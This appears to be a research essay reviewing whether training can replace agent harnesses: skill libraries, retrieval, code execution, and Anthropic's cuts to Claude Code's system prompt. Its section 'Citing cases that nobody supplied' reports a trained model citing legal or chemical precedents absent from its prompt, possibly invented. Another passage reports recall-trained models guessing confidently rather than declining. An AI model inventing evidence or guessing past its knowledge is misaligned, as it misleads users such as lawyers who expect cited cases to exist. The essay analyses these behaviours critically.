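The number of skills affects how well training can replace them. Lu and colleagues trained on at most 2,880 ALFWorld tasks (180 batches of 16), or about 480 for each of their six skill files. The largest public libraries hold around 100,000 skills, according to Wang and colleagues. If tasks called for these equally often, the same amount of training would cover fewer than 3% of them, and most of those only once. The model practises a general habit, such as checking the result of an action, on nearly every task.

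Storing procedures in a model's weights may be easier than getting the model to recall them when needed and keeping them up to date. Suppose each of the 32 million procedures in Reasoning Memory contained 200 bits that a model couldn't already predict. At 2 bits per parameter, storing them would take 3.2 billion parameters, or fewer if the procedures overlap. An 8B model might have room for them, but it would have to recall the right one at the right moment, and developers would have to retrain it whenever a procedure changed.

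In *Skill0.5*, Zhu, Yu and colleagues (2026) therefore train general skills into the model and keep task-specific ones outside it. When the model fails every attempt at a task, they add general advice to its context and train it to reproduce any resulting successes without that advice. Among easy tasks, they favour those where success depends more on the task-specific skill, which is roughly the opposite of what SKILLC does. The aim is to stop the model from memorising a routine and ignoring new instructions.

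The models were trained on three of the six types of ALFWorld task and tested on all six. On the familiar types, Skill0.5 scored 93.1%, SKILL0 85.1% and reinforcement learning without skills 80.5%. On the new types, they scored 58.5%, 39.6% and 43.4%. The scores on the new types fit a test of 53 tasks, with 31, 21 and 23 successes, so SKILL0 and plain reinforcement learning differ by only two tasks. Skill0.5 has a larger lead, but its model received written skills for the new tasks and SKILL0's did not. SkillRL, which also kept its skills at test time, solved 24 of the new tasks.

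How much another skill helps also depends on whether the library already covers the task. *RESOURCE2SKILL* (2026) tested skills for software such as Excel and found that most of the benefit came from the first 200. Going from 400 skills to the full library added at most 0.8 points. But on novel tasks, adding up to 100 newly written skills raised the average score from 41.2% to 62.8%, even though the model already had access to 891 others. It may soon be worth training models to perform common operations, but they still need outside instructions for unusual tasks.

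A drawback of keeping recipes outside the model is that it has to recognise when it needs one. *Skill-Use* (2026) measured this by adding irrelevant skills to an agent's library. Most models reliably chose the right skill when the library held no others, but did so less often when it held ten. They seldom picked a wrong skill, and in most failures they used none. A harness can choose the skill instead, as Zhu and colleagues do by matching the task's wording against each skill, but it may retrieve one that doesn't fit.

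## Facts retrieved from outside

A search harness can raise a model's score by supplying a fact that the model stores but fails to recall, a fact that training could have added but didn't, or a fact that arose or changed after training ended. Only facts of the last kind could not have been learned in training. Most tests of factual knowledge mix these cases, so a gain from retrieval doesn't prove that the model lacked the information.

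### Facts a model stores but fails to recall

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured storage and recall separately, using 13 models and 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test storage, they showed the model the original passage up to the point where the fact appears and had it supply the missing part. To test recall, they asked four questions about the fact, two of them reversed, without showing the passage. For example, a model might know where Oasis played their first gig but not which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

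Leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro stored 95–98% of the facts. They failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third of all the facts without a chain of thought, and 11–12% with one. Rare facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed pages but could directly recall only 63.3% of those it stored. For the most-viewed pages, the figures were 99.5% and 84.6%.

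Using a chain of thought, the reasoning models recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but couldn't recall directly, compared with 5–20% of those they hadn't stored. These results probably overstate how much the models store, because a passage of about 100 words can help a model guess the missing part. Wikipedia is also unusually well covered in training data, so models may lack many facts from a company's files or a specialist archive.

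Reasoning helps even with questions that need only one fact, which is surprising. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think", repeated to the same length. On one set of hard factual questions, accuracy was 20.6% without reasoning, 26.2% with the repeated phrase and 27.9% with the model's real reasoning. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so part of the benefit came from extra computation.

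The content of the reasoning matters too, especially over many attempts. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave the wrong name if it answered directly but the right one after listing the earlier kings. Gekhman and colleagues extracted such lists of related facts, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and showed that the lists helped more than meaningless text of similar length.

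Training can improve this kind of recall without adding a search tool. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) trained GPT-OSS-20B on trivia questions with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers. Its score on new trivia questions rose from 60.1% to 70.0%. On SimpleQA, a much harder set of factual questions, its score rose only from 3.5% to 4.1%, which was not statistically significant. The model may have stored few of those facts before this training.

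### A model that writes its own search results

In *SSRL*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how well a model's own memory could replace a search engine. In a method they call self-search, they prompted the model to write a search query whenever it lacked knowledge, and then to write the search results itself. The model could repeat this several times before answering, all within one reply.

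They then used reinforcement learning to train models to do it better, rewarding correct answers and, to a small extent, the right format. The loss excluded the text of the invented search results, so training didn't directly reinforce any particular statement in them. The table gives average scores on six question sets, four of which require combining several facts. For each of the two methods trained to search, it shows the better of two versions.

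| Exact matches (%) | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, chain of thought | 20.7 | 25.0 |
| Untrained, with Google results | 24.9 | 39.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, ordinary reasoning | 26.5 | 38.6 |
| Search-R1: trained on Wikipedia search, tested with Google | 32.6 | 40.4 |
| ZeroSearch: trained on simulated search, tested with Google | 34.0 | 41.5 |
| Trained for self-search, no outside search | 35.2 | 43.1 |

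Without any outside search, the self-search models beat models that used Google. However, ordinary reinforcement learning accounts for 13.6 of the 18.1 points that the 8B model gained, so the self-search format contributed at most 4.5. Some of the gain may also come from how the answers are worded, because an exact match requires the expected wording. When Ma and Hewitt trained their model, exact matches rose by 27.1 points, but a more lenient measure of the same answers rose by only 9.9.

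The advantage over real search also depends on the model. Qwen2.5-3B reached only 26.0% after self-search training. *Search-E1* (Liang, Ma and Chen, 2026) reports results for the same model trained and tested with a Wikipedia search tool. On the same six benchmarks, these average 32.7% for Search-R1 and 43.7% for the paper's own method. The two papers differ in their search tools and possibly in their test samples, but it is hard to attribute a gap of almost 18 points to those differences alone.

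In a reattachment test, the self-search models received results from up to three real searches per question, and three of the four improved. Llama-3.2-3B rose from 35.2% to 41.9%, Qwen2.5-3B from 26.0% to 32.8% and Qwen2.5-7B from 30.2% to 47.9%. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 43.1% to 35.5%. Fan and colleagues suggest that it had trouble using outside text that differed from what it would have written. For most of these models, self-search training provided only part of the benefit of search, and real search still added a lot.

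### Why many attempts overstate what a model knows

Fan and colleagues also sampled up to 1,024 self-search replies per question before training. Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly in 25.5% of single attempts, but 67.8% of questions had at least one correct answer in 1,024 attempts (pass@1024). Its pass@1024 was 87.2% on Bamboogle, which requires combining facts, and 81.2% on trivia questions, where a model nearly nine times its size scored 81.4%.

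These figures measure whether the right answer ever appears, which can happen by guessing. Suppose a question asks when a university was founded, and the model knows only that the year lies in a certain 500-year period. A random guess is right 0.2% of the time, but the probability that at least one of 1,024 independent guesses is right is 1 − (499/500)¹⁰²⁴, or about 87%.

Most benchmark answers are harder to guess than this, so a high pass@1024 probably reflects some stored knowledge. But to give a user one answer, a system must pick the correct one from its many attempts. Majority voting barely improved the scores as the number of attempts grew, because the models often repeated the same wrong answer.

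In other tasks, such as coding and formal proof, a program can check each answer and pick a correct one. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) raised the share of software issues solved by at least one attempt from 15.9% with a single attempt to 56% with 250. They point out that such gains translate directly into performance when answers can be checked automatically. For a factual question, the natural check is to look up the answer, which requires the search tool that training was supposed to replace.

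Fan and colleagues also found that longer reasoning wasn't worth the extra tokens in self-search. This can be consistent with the results on recall. Gekhman and colleagues compared equal numbers of attempts, with and without reasoning, while Fan and colleagues compared equal numbers of tokens, so a model that reasoned less could make more attempts. Reasoning can improve each attempt and still be a poor use of tokens when only one attempt needs to succeed.

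In the same paper, Fan and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on majority-vote answers to the test questions. Its average score rose to 56.1%, close to its original pass@1024 of 59.4% and above the 48.7% that the 8B model reached with the same method. Voting had helped little before training, so it isn't clear how it could have taught the smaller model so much. Real search then lowered the smaller model's score slightly, to 54.5%.

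### How many facts fit in the weights

Training can add static facts as long as the weights have room. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured that room by training models on random sequences, which contain no patterns to learn. They added up how many fewer bits each sequence took to encode with the trained model's help. As the data grew, the total levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling parameter precision from 16 to 32 bits raised the capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

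Estimates of storage capacity based on facts are lower. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) cites measurements of 2 bits per parameter for facts that appeared 1,000 times in training and 1 bit for those that appeared 100 times. Compressing the weights to 4 bits each, a common way to save memory, cuts the capacity to about 0.7 bits per parameter.

Take a collection of 10 million invented biographies. In the version that *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) uses, each person's details amount to about 47.6 bits, not counting the name. The collection then contains 476 million bits:

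| Estimate | Bits per parameter | Parameters needed | Share of an 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sequences | 3.6 | 132 million | 1.7% |
| Facts seen 1,000 times | 2 | 238 million | 3.0% |
| Facts seen 100 times | 1 | 476 million | 6.0% |
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 0.7 | 680 million | 8.5% |

Repetition may be the main obstacle for a collection of this size, since space is not. If each biography takes 100 tokens, training on all of them 1,000 times takes a trillion tokens, and even 100 times takes 100 billion. Building a search index requires processing each document only once.

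Developers can also store facts in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that they train while leaving the original model unchanged. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured a capacity of at least 2 bits per parameter for adapters on Qwen2.5-1.5B. At that rate, an adapter with 20 million parameters could hold about 840,000 of the biographies. But the test used random sequences, so it doesn't show whether the model could use facts stored this way to answer questions.

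Better training methods seem to reduce the model size needed for skills much more than the size needed for facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 93 open models on 1,400 questions whose answers a model can't work out, such as the founding years of obscure institutions. Accuracy rose steadily with model size. At a given size, it rose by an estimated 3 points over two years, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. It would have risen by about 31 points if the size needed to store facts had shrunk as quickly as the size needed for general capability.

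The link between size and accuracy may look tidier than it is, because Li dropped questions that a weaker reference model answered correctly and a stronger one got wrong. The lack of improvement over time still matters for internalisation, because a small model released next year may have room for more procedures than today's small models, but probably not for many more facts.

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis et al., 2024) estimated which training documents most influenced the answers of two models. For factual questions, the influential documents differed from one question to the next and often contained the answer. For simple mathematical problems, a document tended to have a similar influence on many problems of the same type, and the influential documents usually didn't contain the answer. This suggests that a model can reuse a procedure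 across problems, whereas each unrelated fact has to be stored separately.

### Training on a collection or searching it

A fact in the weights is less flexible than a document in the context. GPT-5 could directly recall 82.9% of the facts it stored when the question followed the order of the original text, but only 74% when the question reversed it. Calderon and colleagues found that reversed questions were no harder in multiple-choice form for almost all the models, so the models could recognise answers that they couldn't produce. A chain of thought reduced GPT-5's gap between the two orders from 9 points to 2. A developer who trains a model on documents should therefore include questions that reverse the order of the text when testing it.

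Li cites evidence that models lose factual details over successive stages of fine-tuning, a loss that doesn't affect facts stored outside the model. In their work on storage limits, Houliston and colleagues also found that teaching pretrained models to use a lookup tool worked better than fine-tuning the facts into them.

The draft-and-verify experiment by Zhao and colleagues seems to point the other way, because training beat retrieval on both tasks:

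| Qwen3-8B | Criminal charges (F1, %) | Reaction types (accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, alone | 55.29 | 30.07 |
| Untrained, in the harness | 60.22 | 79.02 |
| Reinforcement learning, no harness | 62.44 | 90.01 |
| Trained with a teacher that saw the answer | 64.25 | 88.01 |
| Harness-trained, alone | 69.51 | 90.81 |
| Harness-trained, in the harness | 68.41 | 83.62 |

The F1 score gives partial credit when a case involves several charges. The harness-trained model's retained share is 288% for charges and 124% for reactions, but the comparison is uneven. Training used 10,000 labelled examples for each task. When Zhao and colleagues tested the harness, they emptied its memory and refilled it only with earlier test questions and their labels. The harness retrieved nothing for the first ten questions.

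The harness therefore had far fewer examples to draw on than the trained model. A fairer test would put all 10,000 training examples in the harness's memory. If the untrained model then scored about 90% on reactions, training would only have matched retrieval. The same change might also reverse the drop in the trained model's score when Zhao and colleagues put the harness back.

On reactions, the model probably learned mostly from the labels. After training, it correctly answered 90.4% of the questions it had previously got wrong and, given its overall score, about 92% of the others. Whether it had answered a question correctly before training therefore made almost no difference, as one would expect if it had learned the ten categories from the examples.

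Criminal charges, by contrast, number 215, so 10,000 examples give an average of fewer than 50 each, and many charges are easy to confuse. Comparing cases may have contributed to the harness-trained model's lead here. The model may also have learned more from the same labels, because its teacher saw up to ten labelled cases alongside each question.

Some of those cases may have included the current question itself, with its correct label. Training ran for 300 steps of 64 questions, or 19,200 in total, so the program went through the 10,000 examples almost twice. The memory could therefore already contain a question when it came up the second time. Zhao and colleagues don't mention excluding it.

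### Citing cases that nobody supplied

On both tasks, the harness-trained model cited past cases that its prompt didn't contain, and it did so more often as training went on. GPT-4o judged samples of 40 replies, and general legal or chemical knowledge didn't count as a citation.

| Replies citing a past case (%) | Early in training | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charges, harness-trained | 7.5 | 100.0 | 97.5 |
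| Charges, reinforcement learning | 6.3 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Reactions, harness-trained | 7.5 | 75.0 | 90.0 |
| Reactions, reinforcement learning | 5.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 |

This is clear evidence that the form of the harness's reasoning survived. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model learned this form and not the contents of the memory. When the model cites a precedent, it might be recalling a real case it read as a training question, or inventing one that fits the charge it was already likely to choose. Comparing the citations with the training set would help to show which.

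Invented evidence could lead to wrong answers. Gekhman and colleagues used a model with web search to check the facts that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote in its reasoning. On the harder of two question sets, 41.4% of replies with only correct facts reached the right answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On the other set, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Part of this gap arises because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared replies to the same question.

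The harness-trained model still had the best score on charges, so its citations can't have reduced its overall accuracy much, though they may not have improved it much either. GPT-4o also recorded whether each reply weighed at least two possible labels, which is closer to the skill the harness was meant to teach, but the published table covers only the citations. Researchers could test the citations' effect directly by replacing the cited cases with meaningless text and having the model answer again. A lawyer who reads "in a similar case" will expect that case to exist, however the citations affect accuracy.

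The habit is probably a trace of the precedents in the teacher's context, which the student never saw. Liang and colleagues designed their method to avoid a related problem. Their teacher sees the search queries from a successful attempt but not the results or the answer, because they explain that seeing those would make it push the student towards answering without looking anything up. The student keeps its search tool and learns only how to search. With Qwen2.5-3B, it averaged 44.0% on seven question sets, against 41.4% for the best comparable method that used only rewards for correct answers.

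### Answering without a lookup when the facts have changed

A model without retrieval can only guess at facts that arise after training or say that it doesn't know them. Tests by Calderon and colleagues suggest that models usually guess. Fewer than 5% of responses were refusals, partial answers or answers that couldn't be graded, even though the smallest model hadn't stored 85% of the facts. However, the prompt asked for only short answers, which gave the models little room to express doubt.

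Li reports that in May 2024, GPT-4o correctly identified Hackergame as an annual hacking contest run by a Chinese university, but made up the names of its challenges. By February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet could list 19 real ones from the 2023 contest. The names of past challenges don't change, and later training had supplied them. No model can yet be trained on the names for next year's contest, and a model that has learned to produce such lists may produce a convincing false one.

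Training for recall can encourage this. Ma and Hewitt reward a correct answer and give nothing for a wrong one, so declining to answer never earns more than guessing. Fan and colleagues use a similar reward. Suppose instead that a right answer earns 1, a wrong one loses c, and declining earns 0. A guess with probability p of being right then earns p − c(1 − p) on average, which is positive only if p > c/(1 + c). With c = 1, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure. It should always decline to guess a server's access code chosen at random from 1,000 possibilities.

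Li warns that a model trained to refuse when in doubt can score tens of percentage points lower than it would if it answered every question it could answer correctly. Tests that count only correct answers understate what such a model knows, and they don't show how often other models are confidently wrong.

A harness that keeps real search can use the model's uncertainty to decide when to search. Fan and colleagues always used a real search first. After that, they used one only if the model became less certain of each word as it wrote its query, and otherwise had the model write the results itself. For Llama-3.1-8B, this cut the average number of searches from 2.6 to 1.5 and raised the score from 40.2% to 41.7%. For Qwen2.5-7B, which had gained most from real search, it cut searches from 2.6 to 1.9 but lowered the score from 46.8% to 43.4%. These questions have fixed answers, but a model can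 be just as certain of a fact that has since changed, and its uncertainty would then not trigger a search.

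## Code execution and live environments

When a model calls a tool, it decides to make the call, writes it, obtains a result and uses that result. Training can improve how the model makes that decision, writes the call and uses the result. The result comes from outside the model, and a trained model can work it out without the tool only if it follows from information the model already has and takes few enough steps.

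### The model's share of a tool call

Bai, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*, trained models to run Python while solving mathematics problems. They describe each call as follows:

```
code:         c_t = f_θ(q, h_t)
result:       r_t = I(c_t)
new context:  h_(t+1) = h_t + c_t + r_t
```

Here q is the question, h_t is the text so far, f_θ is the model with weights θ, and I is the Python interpreter. The weights θ determine when the model writes code, what it writes and how it continues from the new context, but they don't affect the interpreter. Bai and colleagues also exclude the interpreter's output from the training loss, so the model isn't trained to predict it.

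Training can easily change how often a model calls a tool. Lin and Xu trained Qwen3-8B to use Python, then gave extra reward to correct solutions that ran code early. On AIME 2025, the first call came about 1,000 tokens into the reply instead of about 4,000, and the average number of calls per problem rose from 1.3 to 3.3, but accuracy stayed about the same.

Writing the call correctly is harder, because an interpreter reports crashes but doesn't detect code that runs and computes the wrong thing. Bai and colleagues found that code with a logical error could mislead the model, whereas code that failed to run sometimes helped because the failure made the model reconsider.

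Models can also learn to use results better. In *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter*, Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues (2026) found that stronger models more often checked intermediate results, abandoned failed attempts and worked backwards from the target. Adding these habits to the training examples improved two of three models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gained 6.3% after fine-tuning and 10.7% after reinforcement learning, but Qwen3-8B did worse than with standard training.

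Developers must still provide the tool after such training, as the survey *Work Agents* (2026) notes.

### Two theorems about what a tool adds

Lin and Xu's first theorem concerns correct solutions that a text-only model could reach only by guessing. Its proof uses a random oracle, an imaginary device that answers each new query with m random bits and gives the same answer if the query is repeated. If a model with access to the oracle writes a certain correct solution with probability p, the same model without access has to guess the m bits, so its probability is p × 2⁻ᵐ. When p is 90% and m is 20, this is about 0.00009%. Even with 256 attempts, the chance of at least one success is only about 0.02%.

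Lin and Xu present the random oracle as an idealised version of a hash function such as SHA-256, which turns any message into a fixed-length string of bits. The difference between them matters for internalisation because no procedure can work out a random oracle's answer, which makes it outside information, like the server's access code. SHA-256 is a published procedure that takes 64 rounds of arithmetic for a short message, and a patient person could do it by hand. A model that needed 500 tokens per round could write out the whole calculation in 32,000 tokens, if it made no mistakes.

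The second theorem is therefore more useful for code execution. By this theorem, every token budget has some strategies that fit if the model can run code but not if it has to write out every step. A loop takes a few dozen tokens whether it runs ten times or ten million times, while writing out the steps takes more tokens with every repetition. The theorem as printed uses one problem size for all budgets, but it holds only when the size is chosen after the budget, as in the proof.

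One of Lin and Xu's examples shows the difference. A polygon has m sides of length a and n sides of length b, where a and b differ, and all its corners lie on a circle of radius a + b. The task is to count the pairs (m, n), with both numbers at most 100, for which such a polygon exists. The model reduced the geometry to one equation:

m · arcsin(x/2) + n · arcsin((1 − x)/2) = π

It then wrote a short program that tested all 10,000 pairs for a solution with x between 0 and 1, excluding ½, and found 940. Lin and Xu limit replies to 16,384 tokens, so checking every pair in writing would have left fewer than two tokens for each.

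However, the theorem limits only the strategies a model can use, so it doesn't rule out reaching the answer another way, and this problem has a shortcut. Whether a solution exists depends only on the sign of the left side minus π at x = 0, ½ and 1. If m + n is at most 12, a pair therefore works when one of the numbers is at least 7, which gives 30 pairs. If m + n is at least 13, it works when one of them is at most 5, which gives another 910. A text-only model that noticed this could reach the total of 940 in a few lines.

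The advantage of code also depends on where the data is. Lin and Xu give the example of solving 1,000 linear equations with one line of code, but the equations have a million coefficients. The code saves tokens only if it can read the coefficients from a file, because putting them in the prompt uses up the budget with or without Python.

### Mathematics with and without Python

Lin and Xu compared two versions of Qwen3-8B, one working in text and one they had trained by reinforcement learning to use Python. They tested both on two years of AIME problems and 512 of the hardest problems from Omni-MATH, an olympiad collection.

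| Problems solved (%) | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, text only | 63.3 | 51.8 | 35.9 |
| One attempt, trained with Python | 78.3 | 68.4 | 51.3 |
| Best of 256 attempts, text only | 90.0 | 86.7 | 68.4 |
| Best of 256 attempts, trained with Python | 96.7 | 96.7 | 82.0 |

On Omni-MATH, the gap hardly narrows even with 256 attempts, so chance alone doesn't explain the text-only model's failures on these problems. On AIME, the gaps at 256 attempts are only two and three problems.

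The comparison mixes the effect of Python with the effect of training, because the text-only model in the table had no reinforcement learning. Lin and Xu cite earlier findings that such training, without tools, improves single attempts but doesn't widen the range of problems a model can solve in many attempts. If so, Python accounts for most of the gap at 256 attempts and a smaller share of the gap at one attempt. Testing the trained model without Python would have separated the two effects and shown how much of the gain the model had internalised.

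On Omni-MATH, 15.4% of the problems were solvable only by the model with Python, and 1.8% only by the model without it. The first theorem assumes that a model with a tool can always choose not to use it, but a model that has learned to rely on code may rarely write the text solutions it would once have found. The 1.8% could also be due to chance.

### Learning to predict what a program will do

Developers can also try to train code execution into the weights. *CWM* (Meta FAIR CodeGen Team, 2025) describes the Code World Model, which has 32 billion parameters and learned from recorded runs of more than 120 million Python functions. Each record lists the lines in the order they ran, with the values of the local variables after each one. If a function sets y to x + 1 and returns y, the record of a call with x = 3 shows x = 3, then y = 4, then a returned value of 4.

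The Meta team tested the model on CruxEval, a set of short Python functions whose output it has to predict. A Python interpreter would score 100%. The model was right 58.1% of the time when it gave the returned value immediately, and 87.7% when it first wrote out the whole run, which took about 500 tokens. Reasoning in ordinary language raised its score to 94.3% but took more than twice as many tokens.

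To measure the effect of the recorded runs, the team also trained smaller, 8-billion-parameter models with and without them. Adding the runs raised the CruxEval score from 44.6% to 73.9%, which closed about half of the gap to a real interpreter. But the share of real software issues the models could fix barely changed, at 18.6% without the runs and 18.4% with them. Better prediction of what code does evidently didn't help the models fix issues, perhaps because they could run the code anyway.

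*Debugging code world models* (Rahmani, 2026) investigated where the 32-billion-parameter model goes wrong and found that one weakness was handling strings of text. Strings made up 46% of the correct outputs on CruxEval but 73% of the model's wrong answers. In a more controlled test, Rahmani nested several simple functions inside one another. With five functions, the model was always right on numbers, lists and five other kinds of data, although there were only ten examples of each. On strings, its accuracy fell from 75% with two functions to 25% with five.

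The model handled the string functions correctly 95.3% of the time when they appeared alone. If its errors were independent, five in a row would succeed about 79% of the time, so nesting causes additional errors. Rahmani attributes this to tokenisation. The characters "-." form one token on their own, but the tokens for "a-.-.b" don't include it, so the model can miss the separator. An interpreter avoids this problem because it works on characters.

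Long runs cause a different failure. Rahmani gave the model programs in which every line reshuffles the values of five variables. Accuracy collapsed beyond 64 lines, usually because the model wrote down the wrong next line, and all its values after that were wrong. When Rahmani supplied the correct line at each step, accuracy was 90% even after 128 lines. The model had learned to update the variables but not to find the next line, which an outside program can easily do.

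Even that version wouldn't scale to ordinary programs. A 90% success rate over 128 steps means that each step is right about 99.92% of the time. At that rate, if errors are independent, a run of 10,000 steps would succeed about 0.03% of the time. Longer programs also run into the length limit that the second theorem describes. The polygon program runs roughly ten lines for each of its 10,000 pairs. At about 23 tokens per step, as on CruxEval, writing out that run would take about 2.3 million tokens, nearly 18 times the model's context window.

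A model can occasionally predict something that no finite run can prove, such as that a program will never stop. When it reasoned first, the Code World Model was right about 94% of the time when judging whether small programs would stop. Qwen3-32B, a general model of the same size, did equally well, so this ability probably came from reasoning about the code rather than from training on recorded runs.

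### Tests and proof checkers

A harness often runs code to check an answer rather than to produce one. The Meta team tested this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues. The Code World Model fixed 53.9% of them with one attempt at each. The team then had it write 16 candidate fixes and 40 new tests for each issue, and a program ran the candidates against the project's existing tests and the best of the new ones. Submitting the candidate that did best raised the score to 65.8%, compared with 58.4% for choosing the most common candidate without running anything.

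Voting therefore accounts for about 4.5 points of the improvement, and running the tests for another 7.4. Training on majority votes could plausibly preserve the gain from voting. To preserve the gain from running the tests, the model would have to predict how each candidate would behave in a large codebase, which is far harder than predicting the output of a short function.

A proof checker also supplies computation, since its verdict follows entirely from the proof and the rules of logic. Lin and Xu point out that such a check can stop a wrong line of reasoning using very few tokens. A model could learn to spot many bad proofs itself and so call the checker less often, but anyone who needs a guarantee would still have to run it.

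Some tests also reveal information. A-EVO-Lab describes a factory-scheduling task in which an automatically written skill failed and a human-written one succeeded because it included an instruction never to start an operation earlier than in the baseline schedule. The task description didn't mention this rule, so a solver could discover it only by testing, by inspecting the checker or from previous experience. Once someone knows the rule, training can add it to the weights like any other fixed fact.

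A model can learn to look for another way to check its work when its usual check is missing. *Harness-S* (2026) tested trained agents on software tasks without the specialised support used in training. When something blocked the normal tests, the agent trained with that support wrote its own assertions (lines that stop a program if a condition is false) in 48.5% of cases, compared with 13.3% for an agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. The agent that had trained with the support still had to run the code to check its work.

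### Environments that a model has to observe

The random oracle is a good model of a live environment, such as a user's files, a website or an experiment, though it is a poor model of a hash function. Lin and Xu extend their argument to live environments, where a language model without access has to guess whatever it would have observed.

Many of these guesses are easy. The Meta team also trained the Code World Model on 3 million records of agents working in real codebases, including the environment's responses. They left half of these responses out of the training loss because those responses varied little. For example, a command that saves a file almost always succeeds, so a model can learn to expect success. But it still needs to read the actual response to detect a failure, such as when the disk is full.

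Training can, however, teach a model what to look at and when it has seen enough. Yang, Chai and Wen (*Harness Annealing*, 2026) tested this on questions about large codebases. Their full harness keeps a record of progress, guides the model through four phases (locate, read, connect and answer) and checks its draft answer. They removed these supports in stages during training, but the model always kept the tools for searching and reading files, much as the models in *Harness-Zero* kept a command line.

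All the training examples came from GPT-5.5, which also graded the answers out of 100. The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-9B on two sets of questions.

| Qwen3.5-9B | SWE-QA, tools only | SWE-QA, full harness | SWE-QA-Pro, tools only | SWE-QA-Pro, full harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 59.9 | 66.8 | 58.0 | 66.4 |
| Trained on tools-only runs | 72.5 | 72.9 | 77.5 | 76.7 |
| Trained on full-harness runs | 72.0 | 75.7 | 74.6 | 78.3 |
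| Full harness, then two stages of withdrawal | 77.0 | 76.5 | 77.7 | 78.3 |

After the withdrawal, the harness made almost no difference to the score, and the retained share was about 250% on SWE-QA and 230% on SWE-QA-Pro. But most of the gain came from copying GPT-5.5. A model trained only on GPT-5.5's tools-only runs, and with less training, scored nearly as high on SWE-QA-Pro and 4.5 points lower on SWE-QA, so the harness itself contributed a small amount at most. With the larger Qwen3.5-35B, the full harness lowered the untrained model's score on SWE-QA, so there was no gain to internalise.

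Yang and colleagues also tested how well the model chose between stopping and continuing to look, using recorded situations with the harness's cues removed. Its score on a 100-point scale rose from 64 before the withdrawal to 88 after all three stages. The test supplied the reference reasoning for each situation, so it probably overstates how well the model would decide alone.

The grader saw only the final answers, not the files the model had read, so a well-informed guess could score as highly as an answer based on evidence. Yang and colleagues didn't test the models without tools. Such a test would show how much the model already knew about public codebases, but for a company's private files it would mostly measure guessing.

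Strong models still act mainly through code when their surroundings are new. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) measured tool use by agents that could extend their own harnesses while playing 25 unfamiliar games. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote about 11 tools per game and called them 132 times. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote about 20 and called them 197 times. These figures don't measure how much the tools helped.

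A drop in the number of calls is just as hard to interpret, because an agent that has gone from ten calls to two may depend entirely on those two. *EvoHarness-RL* (Ning, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent to choose when to consult an external workspace with sections for beliefs, progress and experience. The trained agent made fewer and more selective calls, but it kept the workspace. Yang and colleagues distinguish this reduced use from an ability that remains after the harness is removed.

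Removing the workspace would show how much the agent had internalised, which could differ between the workspace's sections. An agent might learn to track its own progress, at least while the record fits in its context, and to apply lessons from experience without rereading them. But it would still have to recheck its beliefs about the environment, because another person or program can change a file after the agent has read it.

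## What has happened to harnesses as models improved

Developers of commercial agents have deleted parts of their harnesses as newer models arrived, and some observers conclude that the models are absorbing those parts. *The Evolution of the Agent Harness* (McAteer, 2026) describes a repeating cycle in which a developer trains a model inside a harness, the model absorbs part of the harness, and the developer deletes that part. The best-documented cases show only part of this cycle. Anthropic deleted instructions without reporting that it had trained them into the model, while OpenAI trained a model to work with a component that is still in its harness.

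### What Anthropic removed from Claude Code

Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt (the standing text at the start of every conversation) for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5. Scores on Anthropic's coding evaluations did not measurably fall.

Much of the deleted text consisted of strict rules. One told the model to write no code comments by default, and never more than one short line. Older models often wrote incorrect comments, so Anthropic accepted that the rule would sometimes be wrong, for instance when complex code needed a longer explanation. The new prompt tells the model to match the commenting and naming style of the surrounding code. Anthropic also removed repeated instructions, which older models had sometimes needed, and examples of tool use,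 which newer models tended to follow too closely.

Instructions for code review and verification moved out of the system prompt into skills that the model loads when it needs them, and the model now has to search for the full definitions of some tools. Users previously saved notes to a memory file with a keyboard shortcut, but Claude now saves relevant notes automatically. The 80% therefore measures the reduction in the system prompt, not the whole harness. Claude Code has gained tools over the same period, and it can now start separate verifier agents that check work against a user's criteria.

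Anthropic still advises developers to describe their product in the system prompt and to write down a codebase's peculiarities, such as a rule that all type definitions belong in one file. A model can't know such a rule for a private codebase until it reads the note or works it out from the files.

A deleted instruction may have been internalised, become unnecessary for some other reason, or never have helped. The comment rule doesn't seem to have been internalised, because a model that had internalised it would still leave out most comments, which is no longer what Anthropic wants. Some of the deleted text may have hindered the model. In transcripts of its own staff's use, Anthropic found single requests in which the system prompt, skills and user gave conflicting instructions about comments.

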